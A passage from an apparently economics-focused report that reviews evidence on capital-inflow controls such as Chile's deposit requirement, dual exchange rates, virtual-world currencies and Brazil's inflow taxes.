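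They also estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the previous month's values of all the variables. The model covered January 1991 to July 1998 and included the cost of the deposit, the domestic interest rate, short-term and long-term inflows, and the exchange rate. To separate cause from effect, they assumed that the authorities never changed the rule in response to other events in the same month. After a typical rise of about 0.2 points in the cost of the deposit, the domestic interest rate rose by 0.1 to 0.15 points over six months, then slowly fell back.

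De Gregorio and colleagues then scaled this up to a permanent 30% deposit, which they took to cost about 1.75 points a year, roughly nine times the typical change. They calculated that the interest rate would be 1.3 to 1.5 points higher. That range may be a little high, since nine times the increase of 0.1 to 0.15 points is 0.9 to 1.4. In the same calculation, short-term inflows fall by about $750 million and long-term inflows rise by about $1.3 billion. These figures imply that the deposit slightly increased total inflows, but the estimates are too uncertain to support that, and De Gregorio and colleagues treat the total as unchanged.

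Overall, they were cautious about the effect on interest rates, despite the figure of 1.3 to 1.5 points. They found no significant long-run effect, and only the central bank's own rate clearly responded. The bank may simply have tightened the deposit when it raised interest rates.

The deposit had little effect on the peso's value. In the vector autoregression, a 30% deposit made the peso about 2.5% weaker after adjusting for inflation, while another of their methods gave a slight effect in the opposite direction. Chile's real exchange-rate index fell from 112.8 in 1990 to 78.2 in 1997, meaning the peso became much stronger. De Gregorio wrote that no theory could support the idea that the deposit would have prevented this rise. Edwards and the economist Roberto Rigobon later found that the deposit made the peso less sensitive to shocks from abroad.

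### The dispute over whether it worked

Short-term debt fell from 19.4% of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 4.8% in 1997, according to the central bank, and supporters of the deposit often cite this fall. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects its figures from the lending banks, reported a much higher share. It counts a ten-year loan with six months left as short-term and includes some trade credit that the Chilean figures leave out. Even so, its data show that Chile's short-term share was low for an emerging market and fell between 1990 and mid-1997, while the share rose in most others.

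Valdés-Prieto and Soto (1998), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Controls*, argue that the deposit changed only the form of short-term borrowing. Using data from 1987 to 1996, they found that short-term credit subject to the deposit fell, but exempt credit rose by enough to make up for it, so total short-term credit to the private sector did not fall. Sweden's bond traders had avoided their tax in much the same way. Valdés-Prieto and Soto conclude that the deposit gave the central bank no additional control over interest rates. They accept that it raised substantial revenue, so some investors clearly paid it.

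Le Fort and Lehmann came to the opposite conclusion. They acknowledge that they helped design and run the deposit and began by assuming that it worked. They estimate that its cost peaked at 3.5 percentage points a year in late 1996, and that at this level it allowed interest rates to be 0.9 to 3 points higher (95% confidence interval). They also found that it reduced total inflows, and that almost all of the reduction was in short-term money.

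Le Fort and Lehmann's main criticism of earlier research is that it ignored how much more willing foreigners had become to lend to countries like Chile. Long-term inflows tended to be larger when the gap between Chilean and foreign returns was smaller, which suggests that they came because investors abroad had more money to place, not because Chilean interest rates were high. If this foreign supply was growing, inflows could rise even while the deposit held some of them back. Le Fort and Lehmann measured foreign supply partly with a variable that equals zero until the end of 1997 and one afterwards, when inflows collapsed. Their result depends heavily on this choice. When they left out any measure of foreign supply, the link between the deposit and inflows became weak.

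Gallego and Hernández found in *Capital Controls in Chile* that the deposit widened the interest-rate gap, lowered net inflows and lengthened the term of the debt, but that part of the effect wore off as investors learned to avoid the rule.

De Gregorio and colleagues tried to measure how much avoidance weakened the deposit. They built an index of its strength that returns to 1 whenever the central bank closes a loophole and then declines until the next one is closed. The estimated effects were somewhat stronger with the index than without it, which is consistent with avoidance weakening the rule. But the index partly reflects their own judgement, because they chose how far it fell each time according to how important each loophole seemed. They ask how far policy should rely on a tool that needs constant revision and gradually loses power.

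Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. All four groups could be right that investors paid the charge, that many also avoided it, and that it shifted at least the recorded debt towards longer terms. They differ most on whether it reduced total inflows. Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff's *Capital Controls* (2007) found the same problem throughout the field, where researchers use different methods and definitions of success and rely too heavily on Chile and Malaysia.

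### Protection against a crisis

By 1997 there was little short-term money left for the deposit to deter. In a paper for the central bank, *El encaje, los flujos de capitales y el gasto*, Le Fort and Lehmann (2000) reported a net short-term inflow of 4% of GDP in 1990 and a net outflow of 2.1% in 1997. Yet total inflows in 1997 were 9.8% of GDP, well above the 3–5% that the authorities considered sustainable. Le Fort and Lehmann estimated that abolishing the deposit would have made that year's excess spending worse. To contain that spending, the government would have had to save more during the boom, or the central bank would have needed a larger deposit and higher interest rates.

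The inflows then fell to 4.5% of GDP in 1998 and turned into an outflow of 1.2% in 1999, although most of the foreign money in Chile was long-term. An investor who owns a Chilean factory or a ten-year bond cannot quickly sell it at a good price, but can protect its value by selling pesos. A firm with long-term dollar debts can buy dollars in advance. Both put pressure on the peso without anyone calling in a loan. Long-term investors do share the losses when prices fall, whereas a bank that refuses to renew a three-month loan gets its money back in full.

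Chile went into recession in 1999 but avoided a financial crisis, and some people credited the deposit. However, from 1979 Chile had also required deposits on foreign loans with maturities of up to about five and a half years, and in 1981 only 19% of its foreign debt was short-term. It still had a banking and currency crisis in 1982, when output fell by 13.6%. Bank supervision was weak then and much stricter in the 1990s, which could explain more of the difference than the deposit does.

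### The cost to firms

The charge also raised borrowing costs unevenly among Chilean firms. Large companies could sell long-term bonds abroad and spread the entry fee over many years, while small ones depended on short-term domestic loans, on which the policy had raised interest rates.

Forbes (2003), in *One Cost of the Chilean Capital Controls*, tested this on publicly traded companies. If a firm can borrow freely, its investment should depend on how profitable the investment is, and its cash holdings should matter little. Forbes found that the smaller firms were short of finance while the deposit was in force, and that the problem lessened as firm size increased. She found no such problem for any group before or after the deposit. The timing is strong evidence that the deposit caused the shortage, but Chile also changed other rules. For much of the 1990s, it allowed only companies with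 good credit ratings to sell bonds abroad, and only in large amounts, and it relaxed these limits towards the end of the decade. Her sample also leaves out the smallest businesses, which have no traded shares.

Andreasen, Bauducco and colleagues (2023), in *Beware the Side Effects*, estimated the deposit's cost to the whole economy. Their model treats the deposit as a 1.75% tax on foreign borrowing by firms that differ in productivity, age and wealth. Young firms can borrow only against the equipment they already own. The tax slows the growth of firms that are past this stage but not yet at their best size, so too little of the country's capital reaches the firms that could use it best. Their measure of this misallocation, the average gap between a firm's return on extra capital and the long-run level of that return, rises by 0.53 percentage points. Wages fall by about 0.7% and output by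 0.8%, and fewer firms export.

Data on Chilean manufacturers showed changes of a similar size, with exporters and highly productive firms affected more. In a separate article, Andreasen, Bauducco and Dardati (2024), *Capital controls and firm performance*, found the worst effects among exporters in industries that need a lot of equipment. The central bank had introduced the deposit partly to protect exporters from a strong peso.

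In the model, a limit on how much firms can borrow against their assets raised misallocation by about 30% less than the deposit did when set to reduce total credit by the same amount, because it spread the reduction more evenly. The comparison does not count any benefit from keeping foreign and domestic interest rates apart, which a limit on borrowing would not provide.

### Colombia, Thailand and Iceland

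Colombia introduced its own deposit requirement in September 1993, at 47% of foreign loans of up to 18 months. In August 1994 it extended the rule to loans of up to five years and set higher rates for shorter loans, reaching 140% for those of 30 days or less. A firm that borrowed $100 for a month had to deposit $140, so the rule effectively banned the shortest loans. The economists Mauricio Cárdenas and Felipe Barrera found much the same pattern as in Chile, with little effect on total inflows and a shift towards longer loans.

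Colombia reduced the deposit to zero in 2000 and brought it back in May 2007, at 40% for six months, as capital inflows surged again and the peso rose. This time it also covered foreign purchases of shares and bonds. Benedict Clements and Herman Kamil of the International Monetary Fund studied this version and found that it reduced foreign borrowing, but that other inflows offset much of the decline. They found that the deposit neither slowed the peso's rise nor gave the central bank more control over interest rates. They also found that it made the exchange rate more volatile, which they attributed to thinner trading. The government abolished the deposit in October 2008, during the global financial crisis.

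Thailand announced a similar deposit on 18 December 2006, after the baht had risen by around 15% against the dollar that year. The central bank would hold back 30% of most foreign money coming in for investment. Investors who stayed for a year would get the deposit back without interest, as in Chile. Those who left earlier would lose a third of it, or 10% of everything they had brought in, several times the Chilean entry fee. The next day, share prices in Bangkok fell by almost 15%, and that evening the government exempted investment in shares.

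Thailand's deposit stayed in force for most other investment until March 2008, although the central bank soon allowed bond investors to hedge against currency movements instead. While the deposit was in force, the baht became more expensive outside Thailand than inside it, because foreigners could not freely bring in dollars to buy baht at the lower domestic price. The deposit separated the two markets, but the baht kept rising in both.

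Chile initially required a 20% deposit and applied it only to loans, at a time when foreign investors were keen to enter. Thailand started with 30% on almost all incoming capital and announced the rule overnight, three months after a military coup. Because the rule covered shares, where foreigners were important buyers, Thai investors expected demand to collapse and sold at once.

Iceland introduced a deposit requirement in June 2016, while preparing to remove the controls on outgoing money that it had imposed after its banks collapsed in 2008. Its main interest rate was 5.75%, while rates in the euro area were about zero, and investors had started to buy Icelandic government bonds to earn the difference. The central bank required investors who brought in new money for bonds or high-interest deposits to keep 40% of it for a year in an account that paid no interest. Purchases of shares and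 direct investment were exempt.

The formula for Chile gives a cost of almost zero for Iceland, because money on deposit costs little when foreign interest rates are close to zero. Yet new foreign investment in Icelandic bonds almost stopped, probably because of exchange-rate risk. Iceland held the deposit in its own currency, the króna, while Chile held it in dollars for most of the period. An investor who brought in 100 krónur could earn 5.75% on only 60 of them, which is 3.45% on the whole sum, but all 100 would lose value if the króna fell. Many investors who would have accepted that risk for 5.75% evidently would not accept it for 3.45%.

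Money continued to flow into Icelandic shares, and the króna rose strongly in 2016, when tourism was booming. The deposit kept bond investors out for nearly three years. The central bank lowered it to 20% in November 2018 and to zero in March 2019. By then Icelandic interest rates had fallen, and investors had much less incentive to bring money in to profit from the gap with foreign rates.

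## Exchange spreads, two-rate systems and the currencies of online worlds

A platform that issues its own currency can charge for conversion without a tax or a compulsory deposit by selling the currency at one price and buying it back at a lower one. Suppose the operator of an agent market sells credits at $1.02 and buys them back at $0.98. A hundred dollars buys 98.04 credits, which sell for $96.08, so a round trip costs 3.9%.

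For trade in goods, this spread creates the same no-arbitrage band as the 2% charge in the chip-rental example, about 2.69 to 2.80 credits an hour. When users trade credits with each other, the spread also keeps the price between $0.98 and $1.02, because a seller can always get $0.98 from the operator and a buyer never has to pay more than $1.02.

The operator earns four cents on every credit it sells and later buys back, or $40,000 on a million credits. When two users trade with each other at $1.00, each saves two cents per credit and the operator earns nothing.

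Competition between dealers does not remove a tax, because every dealer owes it. A private exchange can keep a four-cent spread only if its customers have nowhere better to go. If a rival quotes $1.01 and $0.99, they will switch, and the spread will narrow until it just covers the cost and risk of dealing. Anyone who wants to maintain a deliberate spread must therefore control every place where the currency can be exchanged, as governments often have with their own currencies. Dornbusch notes in *Multiple Exchange Rates for Commercial Transactions* that the International Monetary Fund's 1981 guidelines treated a spread of more than 2% between buying and selling rates as a multiple exchange rate practice, which would have included the four-cent spread.

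### Two exchange rates for one currency

Some governments have split the currency market in two. Importers and exporters use an official market, where the central bank usually manages the rate, and investors use a separate financial market, where the rate floats. If the central bank stays out of the financial market, an investor can take money out only when somebody else brings the same amount in. When investors want to take out more than others want to bring in, the rate falls until the amounts match.

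A fixed spread sets the cost of converting currency but doesn't limit the amount converted. A floating financial rate holds the net flow at zero and lets the cost vary. In a panic, a 4% spread still costs 4%, while the gap between the financial and trade rates widens as more investors try to leave. Frenkel and Razin (1986) point out in *The Limited Viability of Dual Exchange-Rate Regimes* that the market sets this gap if the authorities peg only the trade rate and cap foreign borrowing, but the authorities set it if they peg both rates.

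Belgium and Luxembourg ran two foreign exchange markets, one official and one free, from 1955 to 1990. At year-end, foreign currency typically cost 1.0% more on the free market than on the official one in the 1970s and 1.3% more in the 1980s, and the largest year-end gap was 9.9% (Kiguel and O'Connell, 1995, *Parallel Exchange Rates in Developing Countries*).

One explanation is that people evaded the rules. Gros (1988), in *Dual Exchange Rates in the Presence of Incomplete Market Separation*, modelled traders who move payments to whichever market has the better rate. How much they move depends on the gap between the two rates and the cost of evading the controls, and over time their trades bring the rates together. A country with a fixed trade rate then faces the same constraints as one with a single fixed rate.

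*Risk Neutrality and the Two-Tier Foreign Exchange Market* (Flood and Marion, 1989) shows that the gap could be small even if nobody cheated. A Belgian who bought a foreign bond paid for it at the free-market rate, received the interest at the official rate and converted the principal back at the free-market rate. If foreign currency costs 10% more on the free market and investors expect this to last, they pay 10% extra for the bond but get that back when they sell it, so they lose only on the interest. A 5% bond then yields 5 / 1.1, or about 4.5%.

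If foreign bonds pay 5%, a permanent gap of 10% costs an investor less than half a percentage point a year. If Belgians will accept 4.95%, a gap of 1% is enough to make them indifferent. A 10% gap is a much stronger deterrent if investors expect it to disappear within a year, because they would then lose about 9% of their principal. So a two-rate system gives the most protection when people believe it is temporary.

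Flood and Marion tested their theory on quarterly data from 1963 to 1988. Belgian government spending, output and money growth had no detectable effect on the gap, while American interest rates did, as the theory predicts. But the regression explained only 13% of the variation, and German, French and British variables had no significant effect. They also could not rule out that evasion closed most gaps within a month.

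### Moving payments to the better rate

The simplest way to use the wrong market is to lie on an invoice. When foreign currency was worth more on the free market, a Belgian exporter could bill $80,000 for goods worth $100,000, have the customer pay the other $20,000 separately, and sell that sum at the free rate. This earns only about $200 when the gap between the rates is 1%, which is hardly worth the risk, but almost $2,000 when the gap is 9.9%.

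Traders could also take advantage of the official market without lying. An importer who expected a devaluation could pay a bill early, at the old rate, and an exporter could wait to collect. Reding and Viaene (1995), in *Capital Controls and International Trade Finance in a Dual Exchange Rate Regime*, point out that these shifts in timing are movements of capital, but too closely tied to trade to be assigned to the free market. The Belgian authorities therefore limited how early or late traders could pay, for example to three months early and six months late. They also taxed profits on forward currency contracts that had no connection to trade.

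Reding and Viaene measured how much these extra controls held back arbitrage between 1975 and 1985. They calculated the profit from borrowing francs for a month and lending German marks, with the exchange rate for converting back agreed in advance. The profit averaged only 0.5% a year but reached about 15% a year (1.25% over the month) when traders expected a devaluation. The two markets alone would not have protected Belgian interest rates in those weeks, because the pressure came through the official market. By the time Belgium abolished the system in March 1990, it was "already meaningless in practice", according to the National Bank of Belgium.

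### South Africa's financial rand

South Africa had a much wider gap between its two rates. It used a "financial rand" from 1979 to 1983 and brought it back in September 1985, after foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans and the government suspended repayment of more than half its foreign debt. Foreigners bought financial rand to invest in the country. When they sold their investments, they received financial rand, which they could sell only to another foreign investor. Trade payments, dividends and interest went through the commercial rand. Both rates floated, though the central bank intervened more in the commercial one.

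Between 1985 and 1995, the commercial rand averaged $0.382 and the financial rand $0.267 (Eun, Kılıç and Lai, 2012, *A Tale of Two Exchange Rates*). The financial rand's discount averaged 29.3%, roughly twenty times the usual Belgian gap.

The discount hurt departing investors but helped new ones. At the average rates, $100 bought about 375 financial rand instead of 262 commercial rand. If a bond paid 15%, the first year's interest was 56 rand, or $21.46 at the commercial rate, a return of more than 21%. A fixed spread would have charged new investors too. In *Capital Controls and Foreign Investor Subsidies*, Huizinga, Schaling and van der Windt therefore treat a two-rate system as a tax or subsidy on international capital income, and find that the South African government benefited from it as a borrower. Still, a high return is less attractive to investors who may not be able to take their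 money out at a decent rate. Liebenberg (1995), the finance minister who ended the system, described its abolition as removing an obstacle to new foreign investment.

Anyone who could bring money in at the financial rate and take it out at the commercial rate made a large profit. At the average rates, $100 became 375 rand and then $143. South Africans called this "round tripping", and it required a resident to pose as a foreign investor or give a false reason for buying dollars at the commercial rate. *Apartheid grand corruption*, a report on economic crime before 1994, describes a Pretoria lawyer, convicted in 1996, who had taken 100 million rand out of the country and brought 92 million back. At the average rates, the money he took out would have bought $38.2 million and the money he brought back would have cost $24.6 million, leaving $13.6 million abroad. In 1993 the central bank was investigating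 254 suspected currency frauds of all kinds, worth about 2.7 billion rand.

The two rates nevertheless stayed apart for nearly ten years, contrary to what Gros's model predicts for a leaky system. Eun and colleagues attribute this to strict policing. Only a few banks could deal in foreign currency, they had to record each transaction, and the central bank made spot checks. Banks also stamped every foreign-owned asset, which the owner could sell only to another foreigner through an authorised bank. This is plausible, but sanctions and political unrest also gave investors strong reasons to leave, so the gap might have reopened even as round trips narrowed it.

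### The Linden dollar

Online games and virtual worlds have used their own currencies for more than twenty years. These currencies are the closest working precedents for a sandbox currency, although their traders are people and their issuers are companies that can change the rules overnight.

In Second Life, a virtual world run by the American company Linden Lab, residents make and sell virtual clothes, buildings and land for Linden dollars. They can buy and sell Linden dollars for real money on the company's exchange, the LindeX. According to a fan-run Second Life Wiki, residents trade there with one another at prices they choose, so the company charges for conversion through a fee rather than a gap between its own buying and selling prices.

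Linden Lab raised the fee for buying Linden dollars from 30 to 40 cents per transaction, or 0.4% of a $100 purchase (Linden Lab, 2016). It later introduced a 7.5% fee, which it raised to 10% in March 2023, with a minimum of $1.49 and a maximum of $14.99. At the same time it set the fee for selling at 5%. Its stated aim was to cover rising costs.

A resident who buys $100 worth of Linden dollars now pays $110 and gets $95 by selling them at the same rate, a loss of 13.6%. The buying fee is capped, so it comes to about 1.5% of a $1,000 purchase, compared with almost 15% of a $10 purchase. The selling fee matters more to people who earn a living in Second Life. A designer who wants $100 after the fee has to sell goods worth $105.26. The money from selling Linden dollars becomes dollar credit on the resident's account, which can pay for land or membership. Withdrawing it costs extra, and in 2016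 Linden Lab set that charge at 1.5%, with a minimum of $3 and a maximum of $15.

An operator with this much control can also remove the wedge at any time. In April 2025 Linden Lab cut the buying fee to one cent for 50 hours and left the selling fee unchanged, according to modemworld.me's *Linden Dollar Buy fees reduced to US $0.01 for 50 hours* (2025). Buyers who could wait for the offer saved up to $14.98 per purchase.

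Linden Lab could raise its fees because it had no competitors. Before the LindeX, residents used an independent exchange, GOM, which closed because its owners expected to lose their customers to the official service. The terms of use now allow people to buy Linden dollars only from Linden Lab or sellers it has authorised. Second Life Wiki's *Linden Dollar* warns that people who trade through anyone else risk losing their accounts.

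### The World of Warcraft Token

Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft has a currency called gold, which players earn by playing. For years, unofficial sellers offered it for cash, against the rules. In 2015 Blizzard introduced the Token, partly so that players could buy gold without using those sellers, as PC Gamer's *WoW Tokens can now be converted into Battle.net Balance* explains.

A player pays Blizzard $20 for a Token and sells it to another player for gold. The second player can exchange it for 30 days of play or, since a later change, for $15 of credit in Blizzard's online shop. Looper's *You Can Now Buy Blizzard Products With World Of Warcraft Gold* gives these figures. The gap between the two amounts is $5, or 25% of the purchase price, and the credit can only buy things from Blizzard.

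A Token has a fixed cash price, but according to Blizzard Watch (2015), Blizzard sets its gold price from supply and demand across a whole region. If a Token sells for 200,000 gold, a thousand gold costs 10 cents to buy and brings in 7.5 cents of credit. If the price doubles to 400,000 gold, both figures halve, so the spread stays at 25% while the value of gold moves freely. Blizzard never promises to exchange gold for money, so if it creates too much gold, the gold loses value but the company doesn't have to pay anyone.

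Blizzard also prevents the Token from becoming a kind of money. A player who buys a Token with cash can only sell it, and a player who buys one with gold can only redeem it, so each Token is sold between players only once. If players could resell Tokens bought with gold, they could hold them as a store of dollar value or buy them at low prices and sell them at higher ones.

The Token left a reason for an unofficial market, because players still can't officially convert gold to cash. In the example, a dealer could pay a player $13 in cash for 200,000 gold and sell it for $18. The buyer saves $2, and the player may well prefer $13 in cash to $15 in shop credit. People who collect gold for a living can't pay their rent with shop credit, so they may accept much less. But dealers can't charge more than about $20, since anyone can buy a Token instead.

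### Tencent's Q coin

The Chinese internet company Tencent created the Q coin so that users of its messaging service could pay for virtual goods. Some game companies let customers spend such coins on real goods, and many Chinese people considered the Q coin safe enough to keep savings in, according to the game designer Koster (2009). The authorities worried that it might compete with the yuan.

A press report in La Passerelle's *QQ* says that in early 2007, fourteen ministries and the central bank told companies to stop trading such coins. A joint circular from two ministries in 2009 limited virtual currencies to virtual goods and services from their own issuer, according to Finextra's *China bans use of virtual cash for trade in the wider economy*. Koster stresses that people could still buy the coins with ordinary money; the government was blocking conversion back into money.

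China allowed some resale of virtual currency between users. According to Marbridge Daily's summary of the rules, trading platforms had to check users' identity cards, link each account to a real bank account and keep records of every trade for 180 days. Minors could not use these platforms. The rules made trades easier to trace, which would deter money launderers more than people selling a few spare coins.

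| Currency | Turning money into it | Turning it back | Unofficial market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden dollar | Open, for a 10% fee of between $1.49 and $14.99 | Open, for a 5% fee and a withdrawal charge | Unauthorised sellers, whose customers risk suspension |
| World of Warcraft gold | Open, through $20 Tokens | $15 of shop credit or 30 days of play per Token, but no cash | Gold sellers who deal in cash |
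| Q coin | Open | Virtual goods from Tencent; the state restricts conversion into yuan and bans spending on real goods | Resale between users |

When users can buy a currency from its issuer but can't sell it back, the issuer's price sets an upper limit on the resale price, but there is no lower limit. Nobody pays another user more for a coin than Tencent charges. But if Tencent gave away millions of coins, or users lost interest in its virtual goods, the resale price could fall almost to zero. The financial rand had the same weakness, since its price depended entirely on how many foreigners still wanted to invest.

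### The limit on any spread

Any of these wedges works only up to the cost of the cheapest way around it. If the operator in the first example sells credits at $1.02 and buys them at $0.98, a buyer and a seller who deal privately save four cents per credit between them. They will do so if finding each other, paying a middleman and risking punishment cost less than that in total. If the official spread is s and the unofficial route costs c per credit, traders who can use both face a spread equal to the smaller of s and c.

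Suppose a credit is worth a dollar and the official spread is four cents. A middleman charges one cent per credit, and there is a 1% chance that the operator will discover the trade and confiscate the credit. The unofficial route then costs two cents on average, so traders leave the official exchange, much as Swedish share trading moved to London. Doubling the official spread to eight cents would not limit arbitrage between the two markets any further, because traders would still pay two cents, and the operator would earn nothing from them.

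To keep its four-cent spread, the operator has to make the unofficial route more expensive. It could raise the chance of detection from 1% to 3%, or threaten more than the credit itself. If a trader would lose an account worth ten times the trade, a 0.3% chance of detection adds three cents, the same as a 3% chance of losing the credit. A threat of suspension may therefore deter a Second Life resident who owns land there but not someone who opened an account that morning.

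The cost of evasion varies from person to person. In South Africa, most people could not profitably evade a 29% gap, while a few with the right contacts could do it repeatedly. An unofficial route that only a few people can use takes some of the trade, but the official spread still applies to everyone else. Once the route has enough capacity for everyone, it sets the price for the whole market.

An official exchange that stays open to all limits how far the unofficial price can move from the official one, because nobody will accept a worse deal than the official rate. This limit disappears when the authorities ration currency at the official rate. In Ghana, the government sold foreign currency too cheaply and restricted who could buy it, and the black-market premium rose from 50% in 1974 to more than 2,000% in 1982. An importer who needed one more dollar had to buy it on the black market,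 so shop prices followed the black-market rate.

By then smugglers were taking most of the cocoa crop to Côte d'Ivoire, where they could sell it for a currency that held its value. Ghana's recorded exports fell from 23.9% of national output in 1970 to 11.6% in 1985, so the government had fewer dollars to sell at the official rate. When it finally devalued, inflation hardly responded, because prices already reflected the black-market rate. The devaluation mostly hurt the people who had been getting cheap dollars.

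Ghana is an extreme case, but Kiguel and O'Connell found that two-rate systems generally protected domestic prices best in the first six to nine months of a crisis. After that, traders had found ways to trade between the markets, and the unofficial rate increasingly influenced prices.

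## Measured effects on price gaps, transmission of shocks and volatility

A charge between two markets can allow their prices to differ, reduce how much of a shock passes from one to the other, and make prices more or less volatile. It can have one of these effects without the others. In Ghana, for instance, a wide gap between exchange rates protected very few people. Researchers have mostly studied the three effects separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

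### The same share at two prices

Price gaps are easiest to measure when the same asset trades in both markets, such as a share listed in its home country and sold as depositary receipts in New York. Without taxes or controls, the two prices should stay close together.

A tax on money entering a country should push the price of a receipt above that of the local share, because foreigners prefer receipts that already trade in New York. Restrictions on money leaving should make the local share more expensive than the receipt, because residents will pay extra for a share that they can turn into a receipt and sell for dollars (Auguste 2006). Argentines did this after December 2001, when their government froze bank deposits but still let people buy shares with them.

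Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen (2009), in *International financial integration through the law of one price*, compared the local and foreign prices of shares that trade both at home and abroad. They estimated how fast price gaps closed, and used a threshold model like the one Obstfeld and Taylor applied to consumer prices to estimate the band within which arbitrage does not close them. Gaps generally closed fast and the bands were narrow, especially for heavily traded shares. Controls on inflows made the local share cheaper than its foreign counterpart, controls on outflows made it more expensive, and the size of the effect varied with the strength of the controls.

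The change in the price gap's direction is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Nervous investors or thin trading could widen gaps in any emerging market, but they would not make the local share cheaper under one kind of control and more expensive under the other. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add in *Crises, capital controls, and financial integration* that the finding contradicts the common belief that investors can easily evade capital controls. Some investors can evade them, but if enough could do so cheaply, they would close the gap.

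The evidence for Chile is weaker. Rabinovitch, Silva and Susmel (2003), in *Returns on ADRs and Arbitrage in Emerging Markets*, compared 14 Chilean companies with 6 from Argentina, which did not restrict foreign investment at the time. Using daily returns from 1993 to 2001, they estimated how far the return on a depositary receipt had to differ from the return on the underlying share before arbitrage began. This threshold was 1% to 2% for the Chilean companies and 0.66% to 1.65% for the Argentine ones. Above it, arbitrage removed about 30% of the difference per day in Chile and 40% in Argentina.

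A country without controls had a band only about a third of a percentage point narrower than Chile's. Even that difference may not come from Chile's interest-free deposit, because Rabinovitch and colleagues found that thinner trading was its main cause. They also compared the years before and after 1998, when Chile was removing its controls, and found no significant narrowing. Trading in Santiago had dried up by then, which could have hidden any narrowing. The deposit applied to existing receipts only from July 1995 to September 1998, about a third of the period they studied.

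Another weakness of the method is that it assumes the two prices start out equal, when inside a no-arbitrage band they usually differ. If the limit is 2% and a receipt already trades 1.5% above the share, the gap has to widen by only half a point to start arbitrage, whereas equal prices would have to diverge by the full 2%. The estimates mix these cases together.

### Brazil's inflow taxes

The best figures come from Brazil, which changed its taxes on incoming money many times between 2009 and 2013. Chamon and Garcia (2015) tracked daily prices in *Capital controls in Brazil*. The government announced nearly every increase after the markets had closed and applied it the next working day, so investors had little time to bring money in before the tax rose.

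| Date | Measure | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 2% tax on foreign money entering for shares or bonds | Receipts became more expensive than shares; little effect on interest rates |
| November 2009 | 1.5% tax on creating new receipts | The gap for the oil company Petrobras came close to 2% |
| October 2010 | Tax on money for bonds raised to 4%, then 6% | Some rise in the cost of dollars inside Brazil |
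| March and April 2011 | 6% tax on foreign loans of under one year, then under two | The 90-day dollar interest rate inside Brazil peaked at over 8%, then fell back |
| September 2011 | 1% tax on currency derivatives took effect | The real fell sharply |
| December 2011 | Tax on money for shares abolished | The gap for Petrobras moved back towards zero |

For shares, Chamon and Garcia used Petrobras and the mining company Vale, which together made up about a quarter of the Brazilian market's value. They compared the price of each company's receipt with that of its share at noon in New York, when both exchanges were open. Before the taxes, the gap for Petrobras was close to zero.

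The November measure mattered because, after the October tax, banks could still create receipts from shares already in Brazil and so bring the receipts' price in New York back down. Chamon and Garcia estimate that the 1.5% tax raised the price gap between New York and Brazil by about 0.5 percentage points for Petrobras and 0.6 to 0.9 points for Vale, the most robust effect of any of the measures. Britain's 1.5% charge on turning shares into receipts works the same way.

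These averages are well below the tax rates, as expected if the tax only sets the edge of a band. Within the band, the gap depends on foreign demand for Brazilian shares. The Petrobras gap fell in early 2010 although the taxes had not changed, and it rose again late that year. Banks also tended to create receipts when the gap was wide and cancel them when it was narrow. However, this evidence covers only two companies, and Petrobras sold $72.8 billion of new shares in September 2010, then the largest share sale in history, which may have disturbed its prices for reasons unrelated to the taxes.

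Chamon and Garcia also tested whether the taxes separated interest rates, by calculating what it cost to borrow dollars inside Brazil. Brazilian banks cannot offer dollar accounts, but a trader can get the same result by lending reais and fixing in advance the exchange rate for converting them back. Suppose a dollar buys 1.60 reais, a one-year loan in reais pays 12%, and traders can lock in a rate of 1.70 reais per dollar for a year from now. One dollar becomes 1.60 reais, then 1.792 reais after a year, then $1.054, so the dollar interest rate inside Brazil is 5.4%. If dollars cost 1% abroad, anyone who can bring them in untaxed earns 4.4% with no currency risk.

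The gap between this rate and the interest rate on US Treasury bills averaged less than half a percentage point in the calm years from 2005 to mid-2007, and was around one point just before the taxes began. The first taxes had little effect on the gap, probably because foreign investors could use other routes, such as buying currency contracts from banks abroad, which then hedged through their Brazilian offices. The gap widened sharply when the government taxed short-term foreign loans, which Brazilian banks had been using to bring dollars into the country.

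The gap fell well below 6 points because banks avoided the tax by borrowing for longer. The cheapest way to do this was to take out a loan slightly longer than the limit, which cost little while dollar interest rates were so low. On a three-month loan, the 6% tax cost 24 points a year, so the gap could in theory have become very large if banks had kept taking such loans. Loans of under a year made up about half of all foreign borrowing at first, but almost disappeared once the tax applied to them. When the government extended the tax to loans of under two years, 97% of new borrowing had a longer term.

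The tax on shares produced price gaps close to its rate, while the much higher tax on bonds did not. Chamon and Garcia suggest that pension funds and similar investors, who buy many of the shares, often can't use complicated contracts to avoid a tax, whereas hedge funds can. Investors also have less reason to avoid a 2% tax than a 6% tax. Many investors did pay, and the government's revenue from taxes on incoming money rose from 1.4 billion reais in 2009 to 5.4 billion in 2010.

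It is harder to tell whether Brazil's measures weakened the currency, which was the government's main aim. Chamon and Garcia found no significant effect from the earlier measures. They estimate that after the tax on derivatives took effect on 16 September 2011, the real fell 4% to 10% more than other influences could explain. By the end of that month, foreigners had closed about 93% of the currency bets they held in Brazil on 31 August. But more than a third of that reduction came before the tax applied, and on 31 August the central bank had unexpectedly cut interest rates, which also makes a currency less attractive. Chamon and Garcia acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the tax and the rate cut. Two other studies they cite found a small effect on the currency or none at all.

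### How much of an outside shock gets through

Researchers have to measure a market's protection by how local prices respond to events abroad. A price gap does not prove protection, because a price already at the edge of its band can still fall as fast as the price abroad.

*Capital controls on inflows, exchange rate volatility and external vulnerability* (Edwards and Rigobon, 2009) separates the effect of Chile's interest-free deposit requirement on the peso in the 1990s from the effect of the official band in which the central bank kept the currency. Near the edge of such a band, traders expect the central bank to step in, so the currency moves less whether or not there is a deposit requirement. A simple comparison could therefore attribute the band's effect to the deposit.

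An early draft, Edwards and Rigobon (2001), in *Capital Controls, Managed Exchange Rates, and Vulnerability*, sets out a way to separate the two. They estimated a shadow exchange rate, which measures the pressure on the peso before the band holds it back:

1. They began by assuming that the shadow rate was the same as the actual rate.
2. From its volatility, they calculated how strongly the edges of the band would restrain the actual rate each day.
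3. They used this to work out a new shadow rate, then repeated the calculation until the figures stopped changing.

They then measured how the shadow rate responded to the risk premium on other Latin American countries' debt, the extra interest investors demand for holding it. A rise in this premium usually means investors are becoming nervous about the whole region. In the draft, they let the peso's response vary with the cost of the deposit, expressed as the extra annual yield an investor staying for six months would need.

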